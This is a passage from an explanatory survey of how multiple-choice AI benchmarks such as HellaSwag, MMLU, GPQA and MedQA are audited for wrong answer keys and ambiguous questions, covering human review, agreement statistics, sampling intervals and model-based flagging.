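- the endings differed too much in length, with a stricter limit when the longest was the key;
- at least seven of ten models chose the key without seeing the opening text.

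The last rule removes questions that a model can answer just by picking the most natural-sounding sentence. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the researchers removed the opening text.

GoldenSwag keeps 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the original HellaSwag set. By Claude's count, at most 28.9% of HellaSwag questions have a wrong key, no sensible ending or several good ones, so GoldenSwag excludes more than half of the benchmark for other reasons, such as grammar and length.

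The filtering also changed what the test covers. WikiHow supplied about two-thirds of the original questions but 98.2% of those in GoldenSwag, so almost none of the questions about everyday scenes from the videos remain. People could rate each ending to create a less strict filter, but five ratings for each of four endings would take about 200,000 ratings for the full set. Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave only questions on which people easily agree, so a model could do well on all of them and still be poor at weighing two reasonable possibilities.

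### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Social IQa had five annotators answer each question and recorded the majority choice as the correct answer, so the answer key doesn't show whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0. Researchers who study annotator disagreement propose keeping the votes and scoring a model by how closely its probabilities match the share of votes each answer received.

Suppose that 60% of people answer the question about Ash with "proud", 30% with "relieved" and 10% with "accomplished". If p is the share of people who choose an option and q is the probability a model gives it, one simple measure of the mismatch is

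distance = ½ × the sum of |p − q| over all options

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the model gives no probability to any option that people chose. The table compares three invented models.

| | proud | relieved | accomplished | Distance from people | Matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | yes |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 | yes |
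| Model C | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.3 | no |

Ordinary scoring gives A and B full credit and C none. Scoring against the spread of people's answers ranks C above B, because C's answer allows for both common feelings while B's allows for only one.

This method needs many more judgments. If 60% of the population would choose an option, only about a third of random groups of five people would split three to two in its favour. With 100 people per question, the typical error falls to about five percentage points, but a benchmark of 1,000 questions then needs 100,000 answers. The spread also depends on who answers. Palta and colleagues' annotators all lived in the United States, and people elsewhere might divide differently.

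The votes also don't show why people disagreed. If half choose the first roof ending and half the second, a model has to reproduce an even split that exists only because a distractor means the same as the key. Misreadings and careless clicks also become part of the target.

### Asking for every correct option

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement of a single answer. Its 1,604 questions ask the solver to select all that apply, and each has at least two correct options. One question gives a news report about Bangladesh turning down an offer of soft wheat and asks which topics it covers, with the options wheat, barley, grain, retail, money supply and sugar. Wheat and grain are both correct, so a version that accepted only "wheat" would unfairly mark "grain" wrong.

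The questions come from existing collections of labelled texts on six subjects, including law, biomedicine and news. In most of them, the distractors are drawn at random from the labels that nobody had applied to the text. As with ImageNet, a label can be missing because nobody thought of it, so the researchers needed people to check the answers.

The check had two stages. In the first, five people per question rated how far they agreed that the question and its options were clearly written. A question passed only if more than 80% of them agreed, so all five had to agree. The set had 7,983 questions before validation and 1,650 after.

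In the second stage, three experienced annotators looked for the correct answers. At least two of them worked on each question independently, and if they disagreed, the third settled the answer or discarded the question. They could search the internet and were asked to spend at least five minutes per question. They discarded 47 questions for ambiguity or disagreement and another 46 for other quality problems. Removing both groups from the 1,650 questions would leave 1,557, but the published total is 1,604, which matches removing only the 46, so the 47 may still be included.

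The annotators also saw the original answer and the anonymised answers of four language models. They were instructed to try the question themselves first, but suggested answers can influence people, as they did the clinicians who saw GPT-4's answers to MedQA questions. The final test also included the four models, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, ranked first.

Checking such questions takes more work than checking single-answer ones because annotators have to judge each option separately. If an annotator misjudges 5% of options and the errors are independent, the annotator will make at least one mistake on 14% of questions with three options and on 54% of questions with fifteen, which is the number of options in every law and biomedicine question.

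The scoring rule also matters more. A solver who selects only "wheat" has chosen no wrong option but scores zero under exact matching, which requires the complete set. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of options in both the answer and the key by the number in either, gives that solver a half. The model o3 scored 41.8% by exact matching, and its average Jaccard index was 73.9%. Crowdworkers without special expertise matched the whole set on 17.9% of the questions.

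Asking for every correct option still requires a cutoff for what counts as correct. Models usually selected too few options, and when Xu and colleagues told three models how many were correct, the average exact-match score rose from 33% to 54%. A news report can have a definite number of topics, because it either concerns wheat or it doesn't. For the question about Ash, someone would still have to decide whether "accomplished", at 3.6, is plausible enough to be required.

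### Models faced with no correct option or several

A solver who expects one correct answer can miss that a question has none or several. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, tested this with equal numbers of questions that had one suitable option, none or several. They made the questions with no suitable option by taking out the correct one. They also varied how fully the instructions described the kinds of answer a model could give. These are the results for GPT-4o:

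| Instructions | One suitable option | None | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| describe every kind of answer | 89.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| name every kind without explaining it | 93.3% | 4.7% | 0% |
| leave out some kinds | 90.0% | 32.7% | 0% |

GPT-4o did well when only one option was suitable and badly when none or several were, even when the instructions covered every case. Leaving out some kinds of answer made little difference, but without the explanations it almost never identified questions with no suitable option.

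The zero scores on questions with several suitable options partly reflect strict scoring, which gives no credit for an incomplete set, so they don't show that models can't select several options. On SATA-Bench, where the instructions say that every question has at least two correct answers, the twenty larger models matched the full set on 18% to 42% of the questions.

Some of Ling and colleagues' other figures probably reflect the format of the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the answer on only 12.7% of the questions with one suitable option, but elsewhere in the study it scored at least 98% on single-answer MMLU-Pro questions.

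The earlier paper *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) also found that models often accept a bad option. It replaced the correct options with meaningless text and told GPT-4o that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so on about 60% of the questions and picked a wrong option on the rest.

A model's agreement with the key doesn't prove that a question has a correct answer. In the HellaSwag study, Qwen 2.5 32B chose the key on 83% of the questions for which Claude had found no sensible ending. It could compare four bad endings and pick the least bad, which was usually the original text.

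People also miss changes in how many answers a question allows. During the development of *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), a test for students, some questions allowed several answers and others only one. Too many students overlooked the difference, even with a note directly before the options, so the developer removed the questions with several answers or made them single-answer. An auditor who wants people to report several correct options should therefore ask directly which option or options are correct, as Google's MedQA form did, and not rely on a note in the instructions.

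### Careless questions and real differences of opinion

Disagreement about the roof question comes from careless writing. Two endings describe the same action, so readers have no real reason to prefer one over the other. An editor could fix this by replacing one of them with something the man is unlikely to do. Careless writing also causes the disagreement about questions that are incoherent or whose options don't fit.

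Readers disagree about Ash for a different reason: people react differently to passing a test at the second attempt, so readers can understand every word and still expect different feelings. Adding that Ash would have lost a scholarship by failing again would favour "relieved", but it would create a new question about a different situation, and the original would still have no agreed answer.

One way to tell whether disagreement comes from the wording or the subject is to ask judges for their reasons, correct any fault they name and show the question to new judges. If the new judges agree, the wording probably caused the disagreement. If they are also divided and each side finds the other's answer reasonable, the disagreement probably comes from the subject itself. This test works only if the editor keeps the reasonable competing answers. Replacing "proud" and "accomplished" with "bored"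 and "jealous" would produce near-perfect agreement on "relieved", but only by removing the options people disagreed about.

The word "best" alone doesn't show which kind of disagreement a question has. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) examines 15 questions that all 60 tested models got wrong. Most asked for the best or most appropriate option, and many had very similar distractors. The paper recommends giving enough information to separate the options and making the distractors conceptually different from the answer. An exam board can do this by stating the professional standard it is using. Social IQa has no such standard for how Ash should feel, so a more precise question can clarify Ash's situation but can't settle which reaction is correct.

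## Who can judge a question, and how far judges agree

Judges can disagree about a question because of its wording, its subject or a mistake by one of them. An auditor who knows only that a judge's answer differs from the key can't tell whether the question is flawed or just hard. The more often the judge errs on sound questions, the less likely it is that a miss is due to a flawed question. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a judge misses the key on all 50. If the judge also errs on 2% of the 950 sound questions, that adds 19 misses, and 72% of all the misses come from questions with a wrong key. If the judge errs on 30% of the sound questions, that adds 285 misses, and the share falls to 15%.

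PubHealthBench is a set of 8,090 questions about British public health guidance. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model wrote the questions and that experts reviewed a sample, judging 5.5% of it invalid. Five people who weren't public health specialists then answered 600 of the reviewed questions using a search engine, and they got 12%, or about 72, wrong. At the experts' rate, about 33 of the 600 were invalid, so even if the test takers missed every invalid question, more than half of their misses were on valid ones.

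### From five seconds to half an hour

The audits differ greatly in who they asked and how long those people spent. The table includes GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's First Exam, the set of simple tasks on which recent models still make mistakes.

| Judges | Questions | Judges per question | Time per judgment | Suggested answers on screen |
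|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowdworkers | ImageNet photographs | 5 | 5 seconds | stored label and a rival, unmarked |
| US primary care physicians | MedQA | 3 or more | 4 minutes | none at first, then the key |
| mostly British-trained clinicians | MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 missed | 2 | 29 minutes | GPT-4's answer |
| specialists in the field | GPQA | 2 | about 15 minutes | none at first, then the key |
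| people without special training | Humanity's First Exam | 4 | 1.5 minutes | none |

Crowdworkers can reasonably judge questions that anyone can settle by looking. Judges need training for questions that take training to answer, but trained judges can still disagree, as MedQA's physicians and the physics PhD students did.

Specialists are also expensive. One of GPQA's makers, writing on a site hosted by NYU, puts the cost of that benchmark at about $120,000, not counting the maker's own salary. Each question took roughly two hours of paid time at almost $100 an hour: 30 minutes to write it, 15 minutes for each of two expert validators, and 20 minutes for each of three validators from outside the field. Specialists can also be hard to recruit, because the people who know most about a subject usually have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

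### What GPQA's experts said after seeing the key

GPQA had specialists answer one another's questions. An expert validator first answered without the key, then saw it and commented on the question. The writer could then revise the question, and a second expert went through the same steps. GPQA also tested non-experts, who could search the web. They scored only 34%, where guessing gives 25%, which shows that the answers are hard to look up but is little evidence of whether the keys are right.

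The experts matched the key 65% of the time. If every miss came from a flawed question, 35% of the questions would be flawed, which is why the maker expected "up to about a third" to contain mistakes. But in a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the writer, the expert admitted or described their own mistake in the comments. A quarter of 35% is about 9%, so attributing those misses to the experts raises the estimated share of sound questions from 65% to 74%.

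An admission of error is better evidence than a changed answer, because the expert often says which step went wrong and a reader can check it. But an expert who has seen the key may give up a sound answer, as on MedQA. The other three-quarters of the misses have no such explanation. Some of those questions are flawed. Others are sound, and the expert got them wrong without realising it, since two people in the same small field can know different things.

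The 74% estimate could therefore be wrong in either direction. It is too low if experts made mistakes they didn't admit, and too high if they chose the keyed option of flawed questions by chance. If experts match the key on a quarter of flawed questions, and every unexplained miss comes from a flawed question, a 26% rate of unexplained misses would mean that about 35% of questions are flawed (0.26/0.75).

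Most published GPQA scores are for the Diamond subset of 198 questions. A question could be included if both experts' answers matched the key, or if one did and the other expert had made a clear mistake. LabIndex, a catalogue of benchmark results, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. If this averages the two experts' first answers, both were right on about 63% of the questions, and the other 37% were included because somebody accepted an explanation of one expert's error.

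The maker puts the share of sound questions in Diamond somewhere between 74% and 100%, and guesses that it is near the top of that range. The result depends on how often experts match the key of a flawed question. Suppose 26 of every 100 original questions are flawed, and consider those on which both experts matched the key:

- If an expert matches the key on 80% of sound questions and 25% of flawed ones, both experts match it on 47 sound questions and between one and two flawed ones. About 3% of the questions that pass are flawed.
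- If the rates are 70% and 50%, both match it on 36 sound questions and six or seven flawed ones, so about 15% are flawed.

Both sets of rates give an overall accuracy close to the observed 65%, so that figure can't show which is nearer the truth.

A rate of 50% on flawed questions is possible because a mistake in a question doesn't always hide the intended answer. One GPQA question asks for the Kraus representation of a quantum state, a way of writing down how noise changes it. The first expert got it wrong, saw the key and wrote, "I made a careless mistake, indeed." The second pointed out that the question misuses the term, since Kraus operators describe the process that changes a state, not the state itself. The makers allowed only one round of revision, so this correction came too late. The maker's post also reports an error in one of the formulas. Even so, a physicist told the maker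 that the keyed answer was recognisably right, because it met conditions that any correct answer must meet.

Later estimates for Diamond are in the middle of this range. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or 16, may be invalid. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) checked three suspicious Diamond questions by hand. They found independent evidence of a wrong key in one, called another ambiguous, and found a repeated distractor in the third, which still has one correct answer. Three hand-picked questions can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they confirm that some faults got past both experts.

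Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as "clearly saturated". The leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven misses. If 16 questions are invalid, the model matches the answer key on at least nine of them. GPQA's maker foresaw that once a model has answered all the valid questions, it can gain further points only by predicting the question writers' mistakes.

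### Easy questions that people miss

Competent people can get easy questions wrong even when nothing is wrong with the question, as Humanity's First Exam shows. A typical task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the first, or seed, question in each family of related questions. Of the 1,260 answers, 248 were wrong.

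A reviewer who hadn't taken part compared each of the 248 wrong answers with the question and answer key, and blamed the solver for 244 and the question for four. In one case, three of the four solvers named a real treaty when the question was about an event that never happened. In another, three of the four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. An auditor who trusted the majority would have suspected the key in both cases.

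The rule that at least three people must have solved the seed cut the 315 families to 251, and the later audit cut them to 136. The published percentages make it possible to follow the families by how many people had solved the seed:

| People who solved the seed | Families | Left after the audit | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 159 | 86 | 54% |
| three | 92 | 50 | 54% |
| two or fewer | 64 | dropped before the audit | |

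The audit removed 46% of the families whose seed all four people had solved and 46% of those whose seed one person had missed, so complete agreement did not predict whether a family would pass. One reason is that the audit covered more than the solvers had seen. A family with a sound seed could fail because at least two of its variants were faulty or because the scoring program mishandled answers. But some seeds were themselves ambiguous or had a wrong key. As with GPQA, people can guess what the writer meant, and at least three of the four had still given the keyed answer to these seeds.

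The rule also discarded questions in which the reviewer had found no fault. The reviewer blamed the question for only four wrong answers, so at least 60 of the 64 dropped families had a seed with no reported fault. Much of this loss was to be expected. If every solver had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, about 18% of the questions would get fewer than three correct answers by chance, and the actual figure was 20%. If the 64 families had gone through the audit and passed at the same rate as the others, about 35 would have survived, and the benchmark would be a quarter larger.

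The losses also change what the test covers. People were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and most accurate on visual ones (84%), while the tested models showed the opposite pattern, with 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83% on visual ones. Dropping what people get wrong therefore tends to remove tasks that are easy for models and leave the hard ones. Three of the 23 planned task types, including date and time calculations, had no families left after both filters.

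The rule is defensible for this benchmark, which is meant to test models on things people find simple. A question that half of people miss doesn't belong in it, even if its key is right. In an exam of expert knowledge, dropping every question the validators missed would remove the most useful ones. A stricter rule wouldn't have helped Humanity's First Exam. Requiring all four people to succeed would have cut the final 136 families to 86, although the reviewer attributed every miss on the other 50 to solver error. Kelly and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 86 and found almost the same gaps in reliability.

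### Agreement of 97% and an alpha of 0.32

Auditors often report the percentage of questions on which two judges gave the same verdict. As with the physicians' ratings of MedQA, this number is high when flaws are rare, even if the judges never find the same ones. Cohen's kappa, (p − e)/(1 − e), corrects for that by comparing the observed agreement p with the agreement e expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

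α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the observed rate of disagreement, and D_e is the rate that would result from shuffling all the verdicts among the questions. Alpha pools the judges' verdicts instead of treating each judge's rate separately. It also works with more than two judges, missing verdicts, and ratings on a scale, where a gap between 1 and 5 can count as worse than one between 4 and 5. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

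The human check in *BenchBench* shows how far the percentage and the corrected figure can diverge. Two people independently decided whether each of 146 questions written by language models had a fatal flaw. Both flagged the same single question, exactly one of them flagged each of four others, and neither flagged the remaining 141. They agreed on 142 of the 146, or 97.3%. The calculation of alpha has four steps:

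1. The raters disagreed on 4 of 146 questions, so D_o = 4/146 = 0.0274.
2. They gave 292 verdicts in total. Six were flags, two for the shared question and one for each of the others, and 286 were not.
3. Two verdicts drawn at random from the 292 differ with probability D_e = 2 × 6 × 286 / (292 × 291) = 0.0404.
4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.0274/0.0404 = 0.32.

If the raters had assigned the same six flags at random, they would still have agreed on about 96% of the questions. They actually agreed on only slightly more, and alpha is that improvement as a share of the largest one possible, about 4 percentage points. If half the questions had been flawed and the raters had still disagreed on just four, alpha would have been about 0.95.

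The low alpha rests on only five flagged questions, so it doesn't prove that the raters were poor judges. If both raters had flagged just one of the four disputed questions, alpha would have been 0.56. If one of them had not flagged the one question they both flagged, it would have been slightly below zero. An audit of 146 questions with so few flaws can't establish how well its raters recognise flaws. A better test would include many questions with known or suspected flaws.

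Harris and colleagues had such a set from an early version of their question generator, which made many more mistakes than the final one. Two experts labelled 150 of those questions as valid or as having one of four kinds of fault. They agreed on 81% of the questions, a much lower rate than the raters in *BenchBench*, but their kappa of 0.39 was slightly higher than that study's alpha. The experts found it hard to decide how much context a question needs and when a tempting distractor becomes an equally good answer.

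Raters agreed even less when they used a 1-to-5 scale. In *BenchBench*, alpha for these ratings was 0.02 for the correctness of the key, −0.22 for format, −0.43 for solvability and −0.88 for ambiguity. A strongly negative value means the raters differed more consistently than they would by chance. If one rater gave every question a 5 and the other gave every question a 4, alpha would be close to −1, although both might consider all the questions clear. *BenchBench* attributes the low values to such differences in how the raters used the scale, and relies only on the yes-or-no verdict about fatal flaws.

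### Reading 800 questions out of 8,090

PubHealthBench was too large for people to read in full, so Harris and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 800 questions in two rounds. In the first, pairs of experts judged 150 questions. All the reviewers then discussed every question on which a pair had disagreed and settled on a verdict, which gave them a common standard for borderline cases. In the second round, reviewers from the first judged the other 650 questions individually.

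The written instructions divided questions into good, acceptable and invalid. An acceptable question could lack some context or have distractors that were too easy to dismiss, but its key had to be the best option. A question was invalid if nobody could answer it as written, the key was wrong, or a distractor was clearly better. In most of the invalid questions, a distractor was arguably as good as the key.

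The reviewers' rate of 5.5% corresponds to 44 questions out of 800. A different random sample would have given a slightly different rate, and a 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Harris and colleagues used the Wilson interval, which behaves well when the rate is close to zero. If p is the observed rate, n the number of questions and z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

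With p = 0.055 and n = 800:

- z²/2n is 0.0024, so the first part of the numerator is 0.0574.
- The square root is 0.00815, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.0160.
- The denominator is 1.0048.

The limits are (0.0574 − 0.0160)/1.0048 = 4.1% and (0.0574 + 0.0160)/1.0048 = 7.3%, or about 330 to 590 invalid questions in the whole benchmark.

The next table shows the interval for other sample sizes when 5% of the sampled questions are flawed.

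| Questions read | Flawed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 4.0% to 6.2% |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many questions. The size of the benchmark matters little unless the sample covers a large part of it, so a sample of 800 questions would give almost as precise an estimate for a benchmark of 80,000 as for one of 8,090. An auditor who reads 100 questions and finds no fault can rule out only fault rates above about 3%. The five flagged questions in *BenchBench* are 3.4% of the 146, with an interval from 1.5% to 7.8%.

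These intervals assume that every verdict is right. Suppose that 55 of 1,000 questions are invalid, and that a reviewer working alone catches 70% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the valid ones. The reviewer flags about 38 invalid questions and 19 valid ones, or 5.7% of the total, which is close to the true rate of 5.5%. But a third of the flagged questions are valid, and 30% of the invalid ones remain. An audit can therefore estimate a benchmark's flaw rate well and still be a poor guide to which questions to remove. Nobody rechecked the 650 single verdicts on PubHealthBench. Having a second reviewer judge even 100 of those questions, without telling the reviewers which ones, would have shown whether they applied the common standard consistently.

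### Majorities, unanimity and discussion

When several people judge the same question, the rule for combining their verdicts can matter more than the choice of judges. In *BenchBench*, the rate of fatal flaws is 3.4% if one rater's flag is enough and 0.7% if both raters have to agree. On MedQA, requiring unanimity instead of a majority likewise prevented the removal of many questions.

The table shows the expected results when three judges review a benchmark with 50 flawed and 950 sound questions. It assumes that each judge catches 80% of the flawed questions and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

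| Rule for rejecting a question | Flawed questions caught | Sound questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| a single judge decides | 40 | 95 |
| any of three objects | 50 | 257 |
| at least two of three object | 45 | 27 |
| all three object | 26 | 1 |

A majority vote of three judges catches more flawed questions than a single judge and rejects far fewer sound ones. Requiring all three to agree is better for publishing a list of errors that will withstand scrutiny, but it leaves almost half of the flawed questions in the test. Rejecting a question when any one judge objects makes sense only as a first step, when someone will recheck the flagged questions, which include hundreds of sound ones.

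Real judges' mistakes aren't independent. The three people who each named a real treaty had all accepted the same false premise, and three physicians who trained under the same guidelines may all reject an answer key based on newer ones. Adding judges of the same kind does little to correct such errors, because the new judges will tend to make the same mistakes.

In adjudication, someone examines the reasons behind conflicting verdicts instead of counting the verdicts. The reviewers of PubHealthBench did this as a group, the reviewer of Humanity's First Exam did it alone, and GPQA's makers did it by reading what the experts had written. The reviewer of Humanity's First Exam could clear the treaty question even though three of four people had missed it. A vote would not have cleared it. Adjudication also takes little work when judges mostly agree. In *BenchBench*, it would have required rechecking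 four questions.

But the adjudicator has usually seen the key, and one person who knows the official answer may be too quick to blame whoever disagreed with it. Asking the adjudicator to solve the question before seeing either side's answer would reduce this risk. Adjudication also misses flaws that all the judges overlook, because only disputed questions reach the adjudicator. In Humanity's First Exam, 73 of the families that the audit removed had a seed that all four people had answered in agreement with the key. To find such cases, an auditor also has to reread a random sample of the questions on which everyone agreed.

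## How well models pick out the questions that people should check

Most benchmarks are too large for people to read in full, so auditors often let a model or a statistic choose which questions people read. The choice can go wrong in two ways. It can send people sound questions, which wastes their time, or it can leave flawed questions unread. *Precision* measures the first problem and *recall* the second:

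precision = flawed questions flagged / all questions flagged

recall = flawed questions flagged / all flawed questions

To measure precision, people have to check the flagged questions. To measure recall, they also have to check at least a sample of the unflagged ones. The 2021 audit of ImageNet covered both groups. Precision was 41%, but the experts' error rates imply about 2,200 errors among the flagged images and 7,100 among the unflagged ones, so recall was about 24%.

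Precision also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a model flags 80% of flawed questions and 10% of sound ones. If 50 questions in a benchmark of 1,000 are flawed, it flags 40 flawed and 95 sound questions, so its precision is 30%. If 200 are flawed, it flags 160 flawed and 80 sound questions, and its precision rises to 67%.

### Asking models whether a question is sound

Gema and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on MMLU-Redux, their hand-checked sample of MMLU. The models had to label each question "ok" or "not ok". Some prompts gave two examples of every type of fault, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, and some added five paragraphs from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages.

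The researchers scored the labels with F2, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

A detector with 20% precision and 80% recall scores 50 out of 100, while one with 80% precision and 20% recall scores 24. The more common F1, 2PR/(P + R), gives both 32.

Claude 3 Opus had the best F2, 41.9, when given paragraphs from Wikipedia. Its recall was 83%, but its F1 and F2 imply a precision of about 14% to 17%, so roughly five out of six flags were false alarms. (No single precision fits both scores exactly, probably because they are averages over subjects.) With the same simple prompt but no Wikipedia text, its recall was 27% and its F1 was nearly the same. The Wikipedia text seems mainly to have made the model flag more questions, including sound ones.

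A detector that flags every question has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of faulty questions. On MMLU-Redux, its F2 would be about 24 at the full version's rate of 5.9% faulty questions, or 32 at the first release's rate of 8.6%. Llama 3 70B did not score above 25 with any prompt.

The human labels used as the standard are also imperfect. Three annotators compared verdicts in five subjects with many faulty questions. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether a question was faulty ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic, and was 0.67 in virology. In virology, a second annotator might have agreed with the models on some of their apparent mistakes.

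Auditors can also have models answer the questions and look for answers that conflict with the key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. No model gave the key's answer on 160 questions, and for most of these the key was right. On seven questions, however, at least 36 models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Agreement on one such answer was therefore a much better sign of a flaw than failure alone, but it revealed only six flawed questions.

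### Twelve models against the MMLU key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied the same idea to MMLU in a preprint of December 1, 2026. They ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found errors in 29 of the other 35 keys and left six questions unresolved.

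One of the questions asks how importing an entertainment system made in China affects United States net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. If a household pays $1,000 for the system, consumption rises by $1,000 and net exports fall by $1,000, so GDP doesn't change.

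The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases. Precision would still be 91% if the key were right in all six unresolved cases. The evidence is strongest for the 34 errors that the MMLU-Redux annotators had found separately. The other 29 depend on the judgment of researchers who had picked the questions because the models' answer differed from the key, which may have made them more likely to accept the models' answer.

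The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the second. Automatically replacing every disputed key with the models' answer would therefore have given at least two questions a new wrong key.

Recall was much lower. The 5,406 questions include 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys, or 40%. Adding the 29 new errors to both numbers would give 63 out of 114, or 55%, but that overstates recall because all 29 were found through the models' unanimous disagreement, while any errors that both the models and the annotators missed are not counted.

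These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If unanimity catches 40% of all wrong keys, not just of the known ones, the 63 it caught imply a total of about 157. Of these, 85 were already known and 29 are new, which leaves about 43 that nobody has found. The true number may well be higher, because questions whose wrong keys annotators notice are probably also easier for models to answer correctly.

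Requiring twelve models to agree lowers recall even when each model is very accurate. If every model has an independent 93% chance of finding the right answer, all twelve find it only 42% of the time, while at least eleven do so 80% of the time. A single model that has memorised the wrong key breaks the agreement. Accepting eleven out of twelve would catch more errors but also flag more sound questions. The gain in errors caught would be smaller than this calculation suggests because models' mistakes aren't independent.

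The 40% recall is for wrong keys only. When a question has two correct options, the models may split between them or all choose the keyed one, and in either case they don't unanimously disagree with the key. Wrong keys were only a third of the faults in the first release of MMLU-Redux, so recall for all faults is probably well below 40%.

### Audits with many false alarms

Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, present IslamicTurathBench, a set of 3,465 questions on classical Islamic scholarship. Before releasing it, they used trial runs of language models to choose questions for a second expert review. They flagged a question for any of three reasons:

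- the trial run pointed to a mismatch with the passage in a reading question;
- both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored low;
- two model graders gave the same answer scores at least half the scale apart.

This produced 525 flags on 462 questions. The experts corrected 112 of the questions and judged the other 350 sound, so precision was 24%. The flags still saved time because the experts had to reread only 13% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover unflagged questions, so recall is unknown.

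The precision is low partly because two models can both do badly on a question simply because it is hard, especially in a specialist field. A search for wrong keys would also have missed some of the faults. The experts reworded 82 questions and changed the scoring rules of 58 open questions, for instance by revising which answers count as correct, but they corrected only 12 multiple-choice keys.

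Automatic checks that don't use a language model can also produce false alarms. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a program that looked for exam questions repeated in different years with different official keys. It flagged 27 groups of repeated questions, but manual review found a real conflict in only two. In nine groups, the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation, and in another the examiners had rewritten the options. In 14 groups, the wording was the same but the figure was different. For example, the answer to a question about a plot of bone marrow cells was "lymphocyte" one year and "monocyte" the next. The last group referred to a patient described outside the question.

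| Benchmark | What set the flag | Questions or groups checked | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | twelve models share an answer that isn't the key | 69 | 63 | at least 91% |
| MMLU-Pro | at least 36 of 37 models share a wrong answer | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| IslamicTurathBench | low scores, disputed grades or passage mismatches | 462 | 112 | 24% |
| Taiwanese exams | official keys differ between years | 27 | 2 | 7% |

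The share of useful flags for the Taiwanese exams depends on what counts as a flaw. The program was meant to find contradictory answer keys. But if a benchmark shows models only the text, the 14 groups with missing figures and the one with a missing patient are flawed too, which makes 17 of the 27 flags (63%) useful.

### Why models agree on a wrong answer

If models that got a question wrong chose at random among the wrong options, unanimous agreement on an answer would be nearly conclusive evidence that it was correct. With three wrong options, two such models would agree a third of the time, and twelve would almost never all agree.

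When two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option far more often than they would by chance. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) compared how three models that read images and text answered MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about pictures. When two of the models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% or 27% after the researchers shuffled answers among the questions.

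Models that make the same mistakes can raise false alarms by agreeing against a correct answer key. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 sound questions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss about 10 questions and choose the same wrong option on about three. If they instead share 60 misses and choose the same wrong option on 70% of those, they agree against a correct key on 42 questions.

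Similar training data is one likely cause of shared errors, since models trained on the same web pages can learn the same mistake. But the MMStar figures count any answer that differs from the answer key as an error, so they also include some cases where the models agree on the right answer and the key is wrong. Without human verdicts, nobody can tell how much of the agreement comes from each cause.

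On 134 MMStar questions (8.9%), every model whose answer the software could read chose the same option, which differed from the key. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions candidates for human review rather than errors. They were most common among questions about fine visual detail (14.4%), where the labels may be worse or the models may misread the same small object. The count also depends heavily on how the software handles unreadable answers. An early version filled them in from the key, and correcting that mistake multiplied the count by eleven.

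The number of options also matters. On a yes/no question, two wrong models always give the same answer because there is only one wrong answer, so their agreement adds no information beyond the fact that both were wrong.

Unanimity is also less useful on harder tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers per question on medical tests. On MedQA, all eight agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On the much harder MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong according to the key. An auditor who suspected the key whenever all eight answers agreed on a different one would have to check almost a quarter of MedXpertQA. Yue and Vance got much better results partly because strong models make few mistakes of their own on MMLU.

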